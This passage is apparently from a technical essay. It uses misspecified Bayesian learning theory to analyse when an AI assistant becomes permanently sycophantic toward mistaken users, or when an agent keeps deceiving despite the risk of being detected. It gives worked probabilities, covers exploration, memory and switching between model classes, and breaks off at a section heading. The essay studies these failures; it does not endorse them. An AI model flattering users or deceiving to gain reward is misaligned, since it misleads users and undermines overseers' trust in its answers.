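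The assistant moves towards this mix, whereas it moved away from the 75 per cent mix in the first example. The reason is easier to see with an assistant that starts with no preference between the two answers and keeps a running balance. It adds one for every observation that favours agreement and subtracts one for every observation that favours honesty. It agrees with users when the balance is positive and corrects them when the balance is negative.

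While the assistant agrees, the balance falls by 0.2 per answer on average, because 40 per cent of its observations count for agreement and 60 per cent against it. While it corrects users, the balance rises by 0.4 per answer, because 70 per cent count for agreement and 30 per cent against. So the balance always tends back towards zero. The falls and rises cancel out when the assistant agrees twice as often as it corrects, which is the mix of two thirds to one third. With the approval rates of the first example, the balance instead rises by 0.2 per answer while the assistant agrees and falls by 0.6 while it is honest, so it eventually moves away from zero in one direction and never returns.

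Esponda and colleagues analysed a special case of this model before anyone applied it to sycophancy. Their agent chooses between two actions and observes an outcome of 0 or 1. One action is rewarded if the outcome is 1, and the other if it is 0. The agent believes that its choice has no influence on the outcome, but each action makes its own rewarded outcome less likely, so it is rewarded only a quarter of the time. With new labels, this is the sycophancy model with both approval rates at 25 per cent. The agent never settles on an action, but the share of each action converges to one half with probability one. The same reasoning gives a share of two thirds for the assistant.

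A true two-cycle would require a learner that discards its old data. Suppose developers retrain an assistant from scratch at every version, using only feedback on the previous version. A version that always agrees with users would lead to one that always corrects them, which would lead to another that always agrees. The operator $\Gamma$ describes this sequence if we apply it to one action at a time. An assistant that keeps all its data switches between answers irregularly, while the long-run proportion of each answer becomes steadier.

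These steady proportions depend on there being only two actions. A real assistant could also hedge or refuse to answer, and with three actions the proportions may never settle. Esponda and colleagues give an example in which an agent believes that its actions have no effect on what it observes, and the data from each action lead it to choose the next one in a circle. The only equilibrium, in which the agent chooses each action a third of the time, is repelling, and the shares of the three actions cycle indefinitely. Each cycle takes longer than the last because each new observation changes the shares less than the one before.

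Here too, the wrong model changes how honest the assistant is. Since $p_S$ is higher than $p_H$, a correctly specified learner with data on both answers would always agree with the user. The misspecified assistant answers honestly a third of the time only because it keeps overestimating whichever answer it has given less often.

### Where the 50 per cent comes from

The 50 per cent boundary comes from the assistant's assumption that the two approval rates add up to 1, not from anything about users or honesty. Suppose the assistant instead assumes that they add up to another number $c$ between 0 and 2, so honest answers win approval with probability $c-\theta$. Agreement then looks better if $\theta$ is above $c/2$. An assistant that always agrees estimates $\theta$ from its own approval rate, so it keeps agreeing if $p_S$ is at least $c/2$. By the same argument, an honest assistant stays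 honest if $p_H$ is at least $c/2$. The safe condition becomes $p_H>c/2>p_S$.

This reasoning is sound if $c$ is correct. Someone who knows the average of two numbers and one of the numbers can work out which is larger. The assistant takes $c/2$ as the average approval rate, so if its own answer does better than that, it infers that the other must do worse. When $c$ is correct, the assistant can tell which answer is better from data on only one of them, so it won't get stuck on the worse answer just because it never tries the other. The reasoning fails when $c/2$ is lower or higher than both true approval rates. If it is lower, whichever answer the assistant gives seems better than average, and if it is higher, whichever it gives seems worse.

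The threshold share changes too. Setting the derivative of the weighted divergence to zero at $\theta=c/2$ gives

$$\alpha^*=\frac{p_H-c/2}{p_S+p_H-c},$$

where the margins are now margins over $c/2$. The table applies this to the first example, in which sycophantic answers win approval 60 per cent of the time and honest ones 80 per cent.

| Assumed sum $c$ | Boundary $c/2$ | Pure steady states | Threshold share $\alpha^*$ |
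|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Both | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Both | 75% |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | Both | 83% |
| Between 1.2 and 1.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Honesty only | None |
| 1.7 | 0.85 | Neither | 17% |

At $c=1.5$ the sycophantic steady state is gone. An assistant that always agrees still gets 60 per cent approval, but it now infers that honesty would get 90 per cent, so it switches. Once honest, it gets 80 per cent, infers that agreement would get 70, and stays honest. Both inferences are 10 points too high, since the true sum is 1.4, but the assistant still makes the right choice because the assumption puts the boundary between the two true rates.

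Whether honesty is accidentally protected depends on $c$ in the same way. When sycophantic answers win approval 80 per cent of the time and honest ones 60 per cent, the honest steady state also disappears at $c=1.5$, and the assistant becomes sycophantic, as the correctly specified learner does. In the example with approval rates of 40 and 30 per cent, the assistant would become permanently sycophantic instead of switching endlessly for any $c$ between 0.6 and 0.8.

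Xu and colleagues acknowledge that misspecification can take many forms and choose theirs as a simple, representative one. If an agent wrongly links the approval of two answers, either answer may still become stable when $c$ changes, but the numerical rule will be different. Pushing approval of sycophancy just below 50 per cent would remove the sycophantic steady state if the assistant assumes a sum of 1, but not if it assumes 0.8. To use the rule, designers would need to know what their system assumes about the answers it rarely gives.

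If raters always see a sycophantic answer next to an honest one and must choose between them, the probabilities that they prefer each answer sum to 1 by definition. The assistant's model class then contains the truth, and the only steady state is whichever answer raters choose more often. The regions with two pure steady states or none arise only when users rate answers one at a time, such as with a thumbs-up button, because they may then approve of both or of neither.

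### Other questions and other failures

Users' reactions differ by question. They may welcome a correction to a wrong date but not criticism of a bad poem. Xu and colleagues extend their result by giving each prompt its own pair of approval rates and applying the four regions to each prompt separately. This assumes that the assistant learns a separate $\theta$ for every prompt.

Suppose half the questions are about facts, where agreement wins approval 30 per cent of the time and honesty 80 per cent, and half are about poems, where agreement wins approval 90 per cent of the time and honesty 40 per cent. An assistant with separate estimates for the two kinds of question would be honest about facts and sycophantic about poems. If it used a single $\theta$ for everything, only the averages would matter, and both are 60 per cent. Permanent sycophancy on all questions would then be a steady state,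 even though approval on the factual ones would be 50 percentage points lower than with honesty. Permanent honesty on all questions, including those about poems, would also be a steady state.

*Epistemic Traps* explains hallucination with the same mathematics, replacing the sycophantic answer with a fluent but false one and the honest answer with a true but perhaps less polished one. The assistant treats fluency and accuracy as opposite ends of one scale, so the truthful answer is the only rationalizable action if and only if it is approved more than half the time and the false one less than half. Xu and colleagues say that this adds no new theorem. They relabel the model again for simple cases of deception, in which the assistant either states a plausible falsehood or admits ignorance. The 50 per cent boundary therefore depends on the assumed sum for hallucination and deception too. The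 relabelling doesn't show that hallucination arises in this way. Showing that would require evidence that language models actually treat approval of a fluent answer as a reason to doubt an accurate one.

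## What decides which steady state the agent reaches?

When sycophantic answers win approval 60 per cent of the time and honest ones 80 per cent, the misspecified assistant can settle permanently on either kind of answer. Xu and colleagues write that in such cases the outcome may depend on initial conditions or on chance variation in the training data. We can calculate how much each matters in this example, and what changes if the assistant experiments or forgets.

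### A random walk between two answers

The assistant in the earlier example keeps a running balance of observations for agreement minus those for honesty. If its starting belief treats the two answers alike, it agrees with users when the balance is positive, corrects them when it is negative, and does either with equal probability when it is zero.

While the assistant agrees, the balance rises with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4. When it is honest, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The balance follows a random walk, and whether it ever returns to zero is the *gambler's ruin* problem, named after a gambler who bets one coin at a time until he has none left.

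Let $r$ be the probability that an assistant with a balance of 1 ever returns to zero. The method used for the assistant with early bad luck gives $r=0.4+0.6r^2$, and the relevant solution is $r=2/3$. For an assistant with a balance of −1, the corresponding probability $s$ satisfies $s=0.2+0.8s^2$, so $s=1/4$. An assistant one step into agreement therefore has a 1 in 3 chance of never returning to zero, compared with 3 in 4 for an assistant one step into honesty.

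From zero, the coin toss makes the balance rise with probability $\frac12(0.6)+\frac12(0.2)=0.4$ and fall with probability 0.6. If $x$ is the chance that an assistant at zero ends up permanently sycophantic, then

$$x=0.4\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac23x\right)+0.6\left(\tfrac14x\right),$$

which gives $x=8/35$, or about 23 per cent. The other 77 per cent become honest for good. All these assistants have the same model class, the same starting belief and the same kind of users, so only luck separates them.

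Most of that luck comes early. About 58 per cent of the assistants never return to zero after their first answer. Even the rule for breaking ties has a large effect. The assistant's chance of ending up sycophantic would be 10 per cent if it were always honest at zero, and 40 per cent if it always agreed there.

An assistant that starts with a balance of $k$ in favour of agreement can become permanently honest only if it first loses that lead, which happens with probability $(2/3)^k$. Its chances are then the same as those of any assistant at zero, so its overall chance of permanent sycophancy is $1-\frac{27}{35}\left(\frac23\right)^k$. If it starts with a balance of $k$ in favour of honesty, its chance of permanent sycophancy is $\frac{8}{35}\left(\frac14\right)^k$.

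| Starting balance | Chance of permanent sycophancy |
|---|---|
| 3 for honesty | 0.4% |
| 1 for honesty | 6% |
| 0 | 23% |
| 1 for agreement | 49% |
| 3 for agreement | 77% |
| 10 for agreement | 99% |

If we swap the two approval rates, the table applies to honesty instead. A neutral assistant would then have a 23 per cent chance of staying honest, even though sycophancy would get it more approval.

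### Priors and inherited data

A prior belief works like a starting balance. Suppose two assistants begin by treating every value of $\theta$ as equally likely. One then sees three observations, all for agreement. The other sees 75, of which 39 are for agreement and 36 for honesty. The first now expects agreement to win approval 80 per cent of the time, and the second expects 52 per cent. But both have a balance of 3, so both have a 77 per cent chance of ending up sycophantic. The second assistant's preference is much weaker, but because it rests on more data, each new observation changes its belief less. To predict where an assistant will end up, we need to know both which answer its initial belief favours and how firmly it holds that belief.

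Developers can also create a starting balance unintentionally, by first training the assistant on feedback about an older system's answers. If the feedback covers ten sycophantic answers, with approval drawn at the true rate, the chance of permanent sycophancy rises from 23 to 55 per cent. With a hundred such answers, it rises to 96 per cent. If the feedback covers ten honest answers instead, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

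An honest answer moves the balance by 0.6 on average, three times as much as a sycophantic answer (0.2), which is why the threshold share is 75 per cent.

When the inherited data set is large, the outcome depends more on its share of sycophantic answers and less on luck. Esponda and Pouzo describe how an agent's action frequencies then follow a nearly deterministic path, and they call the set of starting frequencies that lead to a given outcome its *basin of attraction*. Here the basin of honesty is every share below 75 per cent and the basin of sycophancy is every share above it. If 80 per cent of 1,000 inherited answers are sycophantic, there is still about a 9 per cent chance that the balance favours honesty when the assistant starts. With 10,000 inherited answers, the chance is less than 1 in 50,000.

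### Which equilibria can last

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, worked out which steady states a Bayesian learner can reach in general. Their agent chooses among finitely many actions, each followed by one of finitely many outcomes, and may give the future any weight less than it gives the present. They assume the agent's models are right about which outcomes are possible, and that its prior gives non-negligible weight to the neighbourhood of every model in the class.

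Their first theorem shows that if the agent settles on a single action with positive probability, that action must be a *uniform* Berk-Nash equilibrium. In an ordinary Berk-Nash equilibrium, the action only has to be optimal under some belief over the best-fitting models. The uniform version groups together best-fitting models that make identical predictions about the action the agent is taking, and requires the action to be optimal under some belief over the models in each group.

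The agent's belief keeps swinging between these groups, as in the example of the fair coin and the two models that fit it equally badly, so each group eventually determines the action for a time.

In one of their examples, a seller can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Her customers' valuations are spread evenly from 3 to 7, but she considers only two possibilities, an even spread from 0 to 8 or from 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half her customers buy, while her two models predict 37.5 and 62.5 per cent, so they are equally wrong. Because 5 is the optimal price under the higher range, it is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and the only one. Under the lower range, though, 4 is a better price. Sooner or later, enough customers in a row decline to buy that she becomes convinced the lower range is right and cuts the price, so her price never settles.

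The second theorem identifies the equilibria that are robust to unlucky data. An action is a *uniformly strict* Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is the only optimal action under every belief over the models that best fit the data it produces. Once an agent has fully learned from that data, it prefers this action to every other, whichever of those models it believes.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that these are exactly the *uniformly stable* actions. An agent will settle on a uniformly stable action with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, or any other level short of certainty, if its initial belief is concentrated closely enough on models that predict the action's results about as well as the best-fitting ones. This holds for both patient and impatient agents.

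Both of the assistant's steady states pass this test. In each, one model fits best, and under that model the answer the assistant already gives looks clearly better.

Esponda and Pouzo explain the theorem as a self-reinforcing loop. Under models close to the best-fitting ones, the action is better than the alternatives by a clear margin, and taking it produces data that tend to keep the agent's belief near those models. In the random walk, this loop strengthens quickly, and once the balance in favour of agreement reaches 17, the chance of permanent sycophancy is above 99.9 per cent.

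If sycophantic answers won approval exactly half the time, sycophancy would still be a uniform equilibrium but no longer a strict one, because the assistant would expect a 50 per cent chance of approval from either answer. The first theorem doesn't rule it out as a long-run outcome, but the random walk does, because the assistant's balance would be as likely to fall as to rise while it agreed, and such a walk is certain to return to zero. Each return gives the assistant another chance to become honest permanently, so with probability one it eventually does. This could take extremely long, since the average time to return to zero is infinite.

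### Reaching an equilibrium from any starting belief

Stability guarantees only that some starting beliefs lead the agent to an action. Fudenberg and colleagues call an action *positively attractive* if the agent has a positive probability of settling on it from every starting belief that doesn't rule out any model in the class. They prove that every uniformly strict equilibrium is positively attractive if the agent believes that its actions don't affect the outcomes it sees.

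The assistant believes that approval depends on its answer, but it meets this condition once we relabel its observations. We call those that count as evidence for agreeing "pro-agreement" and the rest "pro-honesty". Under model $\theta$, a pro-agreement observation has probability $\theta$ whichever answer the assistant gives, so the theorem applies, provided the model class excludes 0 and 1, which would make one kind of observation impossible. The assistant can therefore end up either honest or sycophantic from every such starting belief.

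A possible outcome may still be very unlikely. For an assistant that starts with a balance of 20 in favour of honesty, the chance of permanent sycophancy is about 1 in 5 trillion.

An example about competition has the same structure. A seller decides whether to produce a little or a lot, and each period she faces a rival who sees her decision before choosing his own output. Two thirds of rivals produce a lot if she produces little, but only one third do if she produces a lot. She believes that rivals choose without seeing her output, so, like the assistant, she mistakes a reaction to her own choice for a fixed fact about her environment. When she produces little, she finds the market crowded and concludes that expanding wouldn't raise her profit, which averages 1.83 when it could be 2.33. When she produces a lot, she finds the market less crowded and concludes that she chose well. Both decisions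 are uniformly strict equilibria, so she may end up with either from any full starting belief.

Without the condition, the agent may never reach a uniformly strict equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues imagine a central bank that can let its currency float or peg it to the dollar. A peg makes a boom more likely but exposes the bank to speculative attacks, which never happen under a floating currency. The true chance of an attack under a peg is 10 per cent, and the bank thinks it is either 10 or 90. If the bank pegged the currency for long enough, it would learn that attacks are rare, so pegging is a uniformly strict equilibrium. But a bank that starts out confident enough in the 90 per cent figure lets the currency float and gets no data on attacks under a peg, so its chance of ever adopting the peg is zero.

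A more patient bank would have to be surer of the wrong figure to make this mistake. Fudenberg and colleagues note a more general result for agents that see each action as a separate slot machine, whose results reveal nothing about the others. If such an agent's model class contains the truth, the chance that it locks on to a wrong action goes to zero as its patience increases. The assistant with early bad luck was an example of this.

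Patience doesn't help the misspecified assistant. It believes that both answers will teach it the same amount about $\theta$, so it sees no value in trying the one that looks worse. From a neutral start, it becomes permanently sycophantic 23 per cent of the time, however much it cares about future approval.

### Exploration

Designers can instead make the assistant experiment whether or not it sees a reason to. Suppose that in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of conversations it ignores its beliefs and picks an answer by tossing a coin. If it otherwise always agrees, the share of sycophantic answers in its data is $1-\varepsilon/2$. Sycophancy persists as long as this share exceeds the 75 per cent threshold, which requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 0.5.

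Even exploration below this level makes the assistant less likely to get stuck. Its balance rises with probability $0.6-0.2\varepsilon$ while it prefers agreement and $0.2+0.2\varepsilon$ while it prefers honesty. Putting these probabilities into the earlier calculation gives the chance that it comes to prefer agreement permanently.

| Share of random answers $\varepsilon$ | From a neutral start | From a balance of 3 for agreement |
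|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

A correctly specified learner needs far less exploration. If it estimates the two approval rates separately and gives random answers only 1 per cent of the time, it will have given about 50 honest answers after 10,000 conversations. By then, fewer than 1 in 1,000 such learners would have recorded an approval rate below 60 per cent for honest answers. Exploration can even become rarer over time, as long as the number of trials of each answer grows without limit. Exploration that fades away would not permanently help the misspecified assistant, because the share of honest answers in its data would fall towards zero.

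The amount of exploration it needs depends on how far each approval rate exceeds 50 per cent. Random answers remove the sycophantic steady state once

$$\varepsilon>\frac{2(p_S-0.5)}{p_S+p_H-1}.$$

If sycophantic answers won approval 52 per cent of the time instead of 60, an $\varepsilon$ above 0.125 would be enough. If sycophantic answers won approval 60 per cent of the time and honest answers won it only 62 per cent of the time, $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 0.91, and almost all of the assistant's answers would be random. With approval rates this close, the assistant would lose little approval by being sycophantic, but its designers may still care a great deal about honesty.

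Heavy exploration also has a drawback. An assistant that prefers honesty but answers at random half the time will still agree with mistaken users in a quarter of its conversations.

If sycophantic answers instead win approval 80 per cent of the time and honest ones 60, the same formulas apply with honesty and sycophancy swapped. The sycophantic steady state then exists at any level of random exploration, but the honest one disappears once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5, so an honest assistant that explored this much would become sycophantic. Exploration helps an agent find the action that wins more approval, which is the aligned action only if approval tracks what the designers want.

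**Timing matters too.** If the assistant answers at random for its first 20 conversations and then stops exploring, its chance of permanent sycophancy falls from 23 to 13 per cent. With 100 random answers, it falls to about 2 per cent. The same 100 answers would have little effect later. After 1,000 sycophantic answers, the balance is around 200 and each random answer reduces it by only 0.2 on average, so bringing it back to zero would take about 1,000 random answers.

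So does the way in which the assistant explores. A coin toss takes no account of its beliefs, but an agent might experiment more when the two answers look close. Esponda and Pouzo represent such behaviour by adding small random shocks to the payoff of each action. In a common version, the assistant agrees with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\tau}},$$

where $d$ is the difference in approval it expects between agreement and honesty, and $\tau$ sets the amount of noise.

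With the original approval rates, sycophancy disappears as a steady state once $\tau$ exceeds about 0.056. This is surprisingly little noise, since an assistant that expected 60 per cent approval from agreement and 40 per cent from honesty would still choose agreement 97 per cent of the time. But its few honest answers mostly succeed, which narrows the gap between the approval rates it expects, so it tries honesty more often and the gap narrows further. This process can sustain itself once honest answers make up about 7.5 per cent of the assistant's data, compared with 25 per cent with coin tosses. If the approval rates were exchanged, honesty would again be the steady state that disappears.

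### Short memory

So far the assistant has remembered everything. Suppose instead that it remembers only its last ten observations and follows the majority, tossing a coin if they are split five to five. It can no longer lock in permanently, because whatever it currently prefers, there is always some chance that the next few observations will go the other way and reverse the majority.

We can calculate how often it holds each preference. Let $p_k$ be the chance that the next observation counts for agreement when $k$ of the last ten did. This is 0.6 if $k$ is above 5, 0.2 if it is below 5, and 0.4 if it equals 5. In the long run, the probability of any particular sequence of ten observations depends only on $k$. Writing it as $f(k)$, we have

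$$f(k+1)\,(1-p_{k+1})=f(k)\,p_k.$$

Adding up the sequences shows that the assistant agrees with users only 8.5 per cent of the time. A spell of agreement lasts 11 answers on average from one tie to the next, while a spell of honesty lasts 92.

Longer memories make both preferences more persistent.

| Observations remembered | Average spell of agreement | Average spell of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 answers | 92 answers |
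| 50 | 74 answers | 1.6 million answers |
| 100 | 314 answers | 150 billion answers |

With a memory of 50 observations, the assistant agrees in only about 1 answer in 30,000 over the long run. But it may never run long enough to reach that average. With a memory of 500, an average spell of agreement lasts 2.5 million answers, and anyone watching for less time could easily mistake it for a permanent steady state.

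Like exploration, forgetting favours whichever answer gets more approval. If the approval rates were swapped, the assistant with a memory of ten would be honest only 8.5 per cent of the time.

In their sycophancy experiments, Xu and colleagues gave language models this same window of the ten most recent observations, over runs of 50 interactions. A learner that followed the majority in that window would rarely stay sycophantic for a whole run at these approval rates. If a language model did so consistently, something other than the evidence in its window would have to be keeping it sycophantic.

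## Would the agent notice that its beliefs are wrong?

The agents described so far never question their own models. Whether they would have any reason to do so depends on what their behaviour lets them observe. An assistant that always agrees with users may see nothing that contradicts its beliefs. But *Epistemic Traps* contains a second model, about deception, in which the misaligned action can produce a great deal of evidence against the agent's beliefs.

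### A gamble on detection

In this model, an agent chooses between honesty and deception. Honesty always pays 10. Deception pays 100 if nobody detects it and −100 if somebody does. Xu and colleagues chose these payoffs for an experiment with language models. If the risk of detection is $\theta$, the average payoff from deception is

$$100(1-\theta)-100\,\theta=100-200\,\theta,$$

which is more than 10 only if $\theta$ is below 0.45.

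The agent knows the payoffs but not the risk, and its model class is the range of risks it can consider. All its models correctly predict the result of honesty, so it learns about the risk only by deceiving. If it deceives in any fixed share of its actions, however small, the best-fitting model is the risk in its range closest to the true one. In the sycophancy model, the best-fitting model depends on how often the agent gives each answer.

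Suppose the true risk is 0.7, so deception loses 40 on average. The table shows three agents that differ only in the risks they can consider.

| Agent | Range of risks | Best fit if it deceives | Payoff it then expects from deception | Pure steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 80 | Deception |
| Conflicted | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.6 | −20 | Honesty |
| Pessimistic | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | −80 | Honesty |

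The overconfident agent deceives under every belief it can hold. Each detection pushes its estimate of the chance of being caught towards 0.1, but never above it. The agent expects to gain 80 per attempt but actually loses 40 on average, and it never switches to honesty, which would yield 10.

The pessimistic agent is honest under every belief it can hold, so it never tests the risk of deceiving. It would stay honest even if nobody ever detected deception and it could earn 100 every time by deceiving. If something forced it to deceive, repeated success would lower its estimate of the risk only to 0.9, and it would go back to being honest.

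The names describe where an agent's range of risks lies relative to the threshold, which depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for detection rose from 100 to 1,000, deception would be worthwhile only below a risk of about 0.08. The overconfident agent's range would then include risks on both sides of the threshold. Once it had come to believe that the risk was at least 0.1, it would become honest.

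### Why the conflicted agent stops deceiving

Xu and colleagues show that both actions are Berk-Nash rationalizable for the conflicted agent, although only honesty is an equilibrium. Deception survives the elimination procedure because an agent that is always honest may hold any belief in its range, including that the risk is 0.1, which makes deception look best. They call this state "brittle alignment" because the agent stays safe only while it is pessimistic enough.

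But a Bayesian learner that acts on the optimistic belief will soon lose it. Suppose the agent has only two models, with risks of 0.1 and 0.6, and gives them equal weight. The average risk is 0.35, so the agent expects to gain 30 from deception and tries it. If the first attempt fails, the weight on the 0.6 model rises to 86 per cent. The agent now expects to lose about 6 from deception, so it becomes honest. Being honest gives it no evidence about the risk, so its belief stays the same and it never deceives again.

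If the first attempt succeeds, the agent tries again, but a failure on the second attempt still stops it. With a true risk of 0.7, 91 per cent of such agents give up deception within two attempts, and the average number of attempts is 1.6. A more stubborn agent, which starts with a weight of only one in a thousand on the 0.6 model, gives up after eight or nine attempts on average.

The same argument applies to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.6. Per attempt, the data favour a risk of 0.6 over any risk below 0.45 by at least 0.106 in log-probability, so after 50 deceptions they would typically favour 0.6 over 0.45 by about 200 to 1. Esponda and Pouzo prove more generally that the weight on models that fit clearly worse than the best one shrinks exponentially with the number of observations.

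With probability one, the agent deceives only finitely often. Under Bayes' rule, evidence about the risk accumulates with the number of deceptions, not their share of all actions. Infinitely many deceptions, however far apart, would therefore produce unlimited evidence, and the agent would stop. The rationalizability calculation can't rule out deception that continues forever but becomes rarer and rarer, because the share of deceptive actions then falls to zero and the weighted divergence no longer excludes any belief.

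The label "rationalizable" overstates how long deception can last here. It also makes the conflicted agent's honesty sound more fragile than it is, at least at this level of risk. The agent can't drift towards optimism while it is honest, and if something else made it optimistic, a few detections would correct its beliefs.

However, this argument depends on the agent having a lasting memory. If the agent with two models remembered only its last ten observations, as the language models did in the experiment, it would be honest for ten rounds after a detection, then forget the detection, return to its starting belief and deceive again. Deception would make up about 14 per cent of its actions indefinitely. So when a conflicted agent keeps deceiving, the cause might be its short memory.

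### Honesty that depends on ignorance

At a true risk of 0.2, deception yields 60 on average, more than honesty does. The overconfident and pessimistic agents behave as before, but the conflicted agent now has two steady states. In one, it keeps deceiving, learns that the risk is 0.2, and so has good reason to continue. In the other, it is honest, believes that the risk is high, and observes nothing that contradicts this belief.

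The agent is right that deception earns more here, because the feedback itself rewards the misaligned action, so deception isn't a trap. The honest agent is the one with the mistaken belief, since it has not tested the risk enough to find out how low it is. Xu and colleagues call its situation a "self-confirming equilibrium of ignorance". It forgoes 50 per round, which benefits its designers.

An agent can also reach this state after trying deception. If it starts with equal weight on detection risks of 0.1 and 0.6 and the true risk is 0.2, early detections make it permanently honest about 52 per cent of the time. The same kind of bad luck made an assistant with a correct model class give up honesty, but here it leads to the aligned action. Encouraging these honest agents to explore more would turn many of them into deceivers.

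Xu and colleagues conclude more broadly that long-run behaviour depends on the agent's possible beliefs and the payoff threshold, not on the true risk. This is right for the overconfident and pessimistic agents but misleading for the conflicted agent, which can keep deceiving forever when the true risk is 0.2 but soon stops when it is 0.7. Better detection would therefore work on this agent, provided it sometimes tries to deceive or already has accurate information about the risk.

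### Which errors show up in the data

The always-agreeing assistant and the overconfident deceiver both have false beliefs that cost them reward. But they would have very different chances of noticing.

Users approve of agreement 60 per cent of the time and would approve of honesty 80 per cent of the time. The assistant that always agrees predicts its own approval rate exactly. Its only error is believing that honest answers would get 40 per cent approval, and no statistical test could detect that error from reactions to agreement alone.

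Each honest answer would provide evidence against that belief. The true model has an average advantage of

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6}=0.335$$

in log-probability per honest answer. The unit is the *nat*, and 4.6 nats correspond to odds of 100 to 1. Fourteen honest answers would typically be enough to reach such odds.

For the overconfident deceiver, the corresponding calculation uses its highest possible risk, 0.1, and the true risk, 0.7:

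$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.1}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.9}=1.03.$$

The agent gets this much contrary evidence from every attempt, without changing its behaviour. After five attempts the data typically favour the true model by about 175 to 1. The exact ratio depends on luck, and would be 800 to 1 after four detections in five attempts and 38 to 1 after three. After 20 attempts the ratio would typically be about a billion to one.

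The next table compares several of the steady states described so far. The last column gives the typical number of actions before the data favour the true model over the agent's best-fitting one by 100 to 1.

| Steady state | Divergence per action (nats) | Actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant always agrees (approval 60% for agreement, 80% for honesty) | 0 | No number is enough |
| Same assistant agrees nine times in ten, because a fifth of its answers are random | 0.030 | About 150 |
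| Assistant agrees two thirds of the time (approval 40% for agreement, 30% for honesty) | 0.041 | About 110 |
| Conflicted agent is always honest | 0 | No number is enough |
| Agent always deceives, highest possible belief 0.4, true risk 0.5 | 0.020 | About 225 |
| Agent always deceives, highest possible belief 0.1, true risk 0.7 | 1.03 | 4 or 5 |

The zeros in the table are for the self-confirming equilibria. In the other cases, an agent that could compare its model with a better one would eventually find out that its own was wrong, though not always quickly. For example, an agent might be unable to believe in a risk above 0.4 when the true risk is 0.5. It expects to earn 20 from deception but gets nothing on average, while honesty would earn it 10. Its belief leads to the wrong action every time, but is close enough to the truth that the error takes a couple of hundred attempts to show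 clearly.

In the theory so far, this evidence has no effect, because the agent never considers that its model class may be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo think this assumption is natural for a bias that the agent doesn't recognise, but add that in many settings agents know their models are approximations.

### Comparing one model class with another

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent with a current model class and one rival. Within the current class, the agent learns by Bayes' rule and takes the action it believes is best. It also tracks how probable each class made all the data so far, averaging over the models in the class with their starting weights. If the rival made the data more probable than the current class did by more than a fixed factor, say 20, the agent switches to the rival. It can later switch back by the same rule.

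A model class *persists* against a rival if the agent has a positive probability of eventually using that class forever. It is *globally robust* if, from some starting belief, it persists against every possible rival, including one that contains the truth. Ba proves that a class is globally robust exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium that a learner could settle into without ever switching. An agent can therefore keep using a wrong model class even with infinite data.

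The sycophantic assistant can be in this position. As long as it always agrees, a rival that treats the two approval rates separately can do no better than predict 60 per cent approval for agreement, and the assistant's own best-fitting model already predicts that. Its model class therefore survives even in competition with the truth. (Strictly, Ba's theorem covers classes with finitely many models, one of which would have to give exactly 60 per cent.)

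The starting belief matters too, because the agent might switch before it reaches the equilibrium. The equilibrium is robust against every rival only if the models that support it start with a combined weight greater than one divided by the switching factor, which is 5 per cent for a factor of 20. Suppose the rival is the true model, and the model with 60 per cent approval starts with a weight of 10 per cent. The assistant's class of models then makes any record of sycophantic answers at least a tenth as probable as the rival does. Since the rival can never make the record more than ten times as probable as the class does, it stays below the factor of 20 and the assistant doesn't switch.

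The overconfident deceiver, by contrast, has no self-confirming equilibrium, because even its best model predicts far too few detections. If the rival class contains the true risk, the agent will eventually abandon its own class, however reluctant it is to switch. This would take three or four attempts on average if the agent requires a factor of 20 to switch, and about 14 if it requires a factor of a million. It would then believe the risk is 0.7 and become honest.

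The same rule therefore removes the deceptive trap but can leave the sycophantic one in place. This is because an agent learns about the risk when it deceives, but learns nothing about honesty when it agrees. It doesn't mean that deception is easier to correct in general. Ba finds the same asymmetry among investors in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), an earlier version of the paper. Extreme pessimists stay out of the market and never learn that they are wrong, whereas extreme optimists trade and gradually discover the true conditions. The conflicted agent that stays honest at a true risk of 0.2 resembles the pessimistic investor.

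How soon the agent changes its behaviour also depends on which rival beliefs it considers. Suppose the overconfident agent can raise its estimate of the risk only in steps of 0.1, comparing 0.1 with 0.2, then 0.2 with 0.3. Each step fits the data better, but the agent keeps deceiving until its estimate reaches 0.5. With a switching factor of 20, it would stop after about 30 attempts, compared with three or four if it could consider 0.7 directly. If it could never consider a risk above 0.4, it would replace its beliefs several times without changing its behaviour.

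Ba notes that an agent with a low switching factor, which switches readily, can also abandon a correct model class after misleading data and then get stuck with a wrong one. An assistant that estimated the two approval rates separately could, after an unlucky run of honest answers, adopt the single scale and begin to agree with users. It would then stop getting data that could reveal the mistake. A simple wrong class can also be more robust than the correct one, because the correct class may spread its starting weight over many possibilities while the wrong one concentrates its weight on a few that happen to fit.

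### Doubt that leads to a test

Ba's agent acts as though it will never switch model classes. It compares the two classes only on the data that come up anyway, and does not experiment to find out which is better. Ba chose this assumption deliberately, for complex situations in which people rarely change their models, but the sycophancy case depends heavily on it.

Suppose instead that the assistant sees a 1 per cent chance that honest answers win approval 80 per cent of the time, and a 99 per cent chance that they win it 40 per cent of the time. If the 40 per cent figure is right, the assistant would lose about 2.8 approvals by testing 14 honest answers. If the 80 per cent figure is right, it would gain 0.2 approvals from honesty in every later conversation. The test becomes worthwhile once the assistant expects to have about 1,400 conversations, which is very few for an assistant with many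 users.

Patience did not help the misspecified assistant earlier, because under its own models both answers were equally informative. Patience could be enough to get it out of the trap if it also had even a slight doubt about those models. But it has to doubt the right thing. An assistant that suspected it was wrong about how much approval agreement gets would test that estimate, find it accurate, and carry on agreeing.

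### Replacing models through competition

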